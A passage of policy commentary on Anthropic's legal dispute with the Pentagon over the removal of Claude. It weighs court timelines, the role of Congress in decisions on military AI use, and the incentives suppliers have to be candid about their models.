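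The dispute is mixed evidence that democracies can correct their mistakes. Anthropic could refuse in public, sue within two weeks and win in one court, which no Chinese company could expect to do against its defence ministry. However, the 180-day deadline for removing Claude expired on 2 September, more than three weeks before the Washington court ruled, even though the judges had expedited the case. If Anthropic wins a rehearing, the ruling will come after the Pentagon has had time to replace its software and retrain its staff. The courts can also decide only whether Hegseth acted lawfully, and it is up to Congress to decide whether the military should use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

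The designation may also make the Pentagon's remaining suppliers less candid. A company that doubts its model is reliable enough to choose targets now has a commercial reason to say less. Chinese officials had a much stronger reason to do so after Peng Dehuai's fall. Even so, within days of the lawsuits, staff at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.
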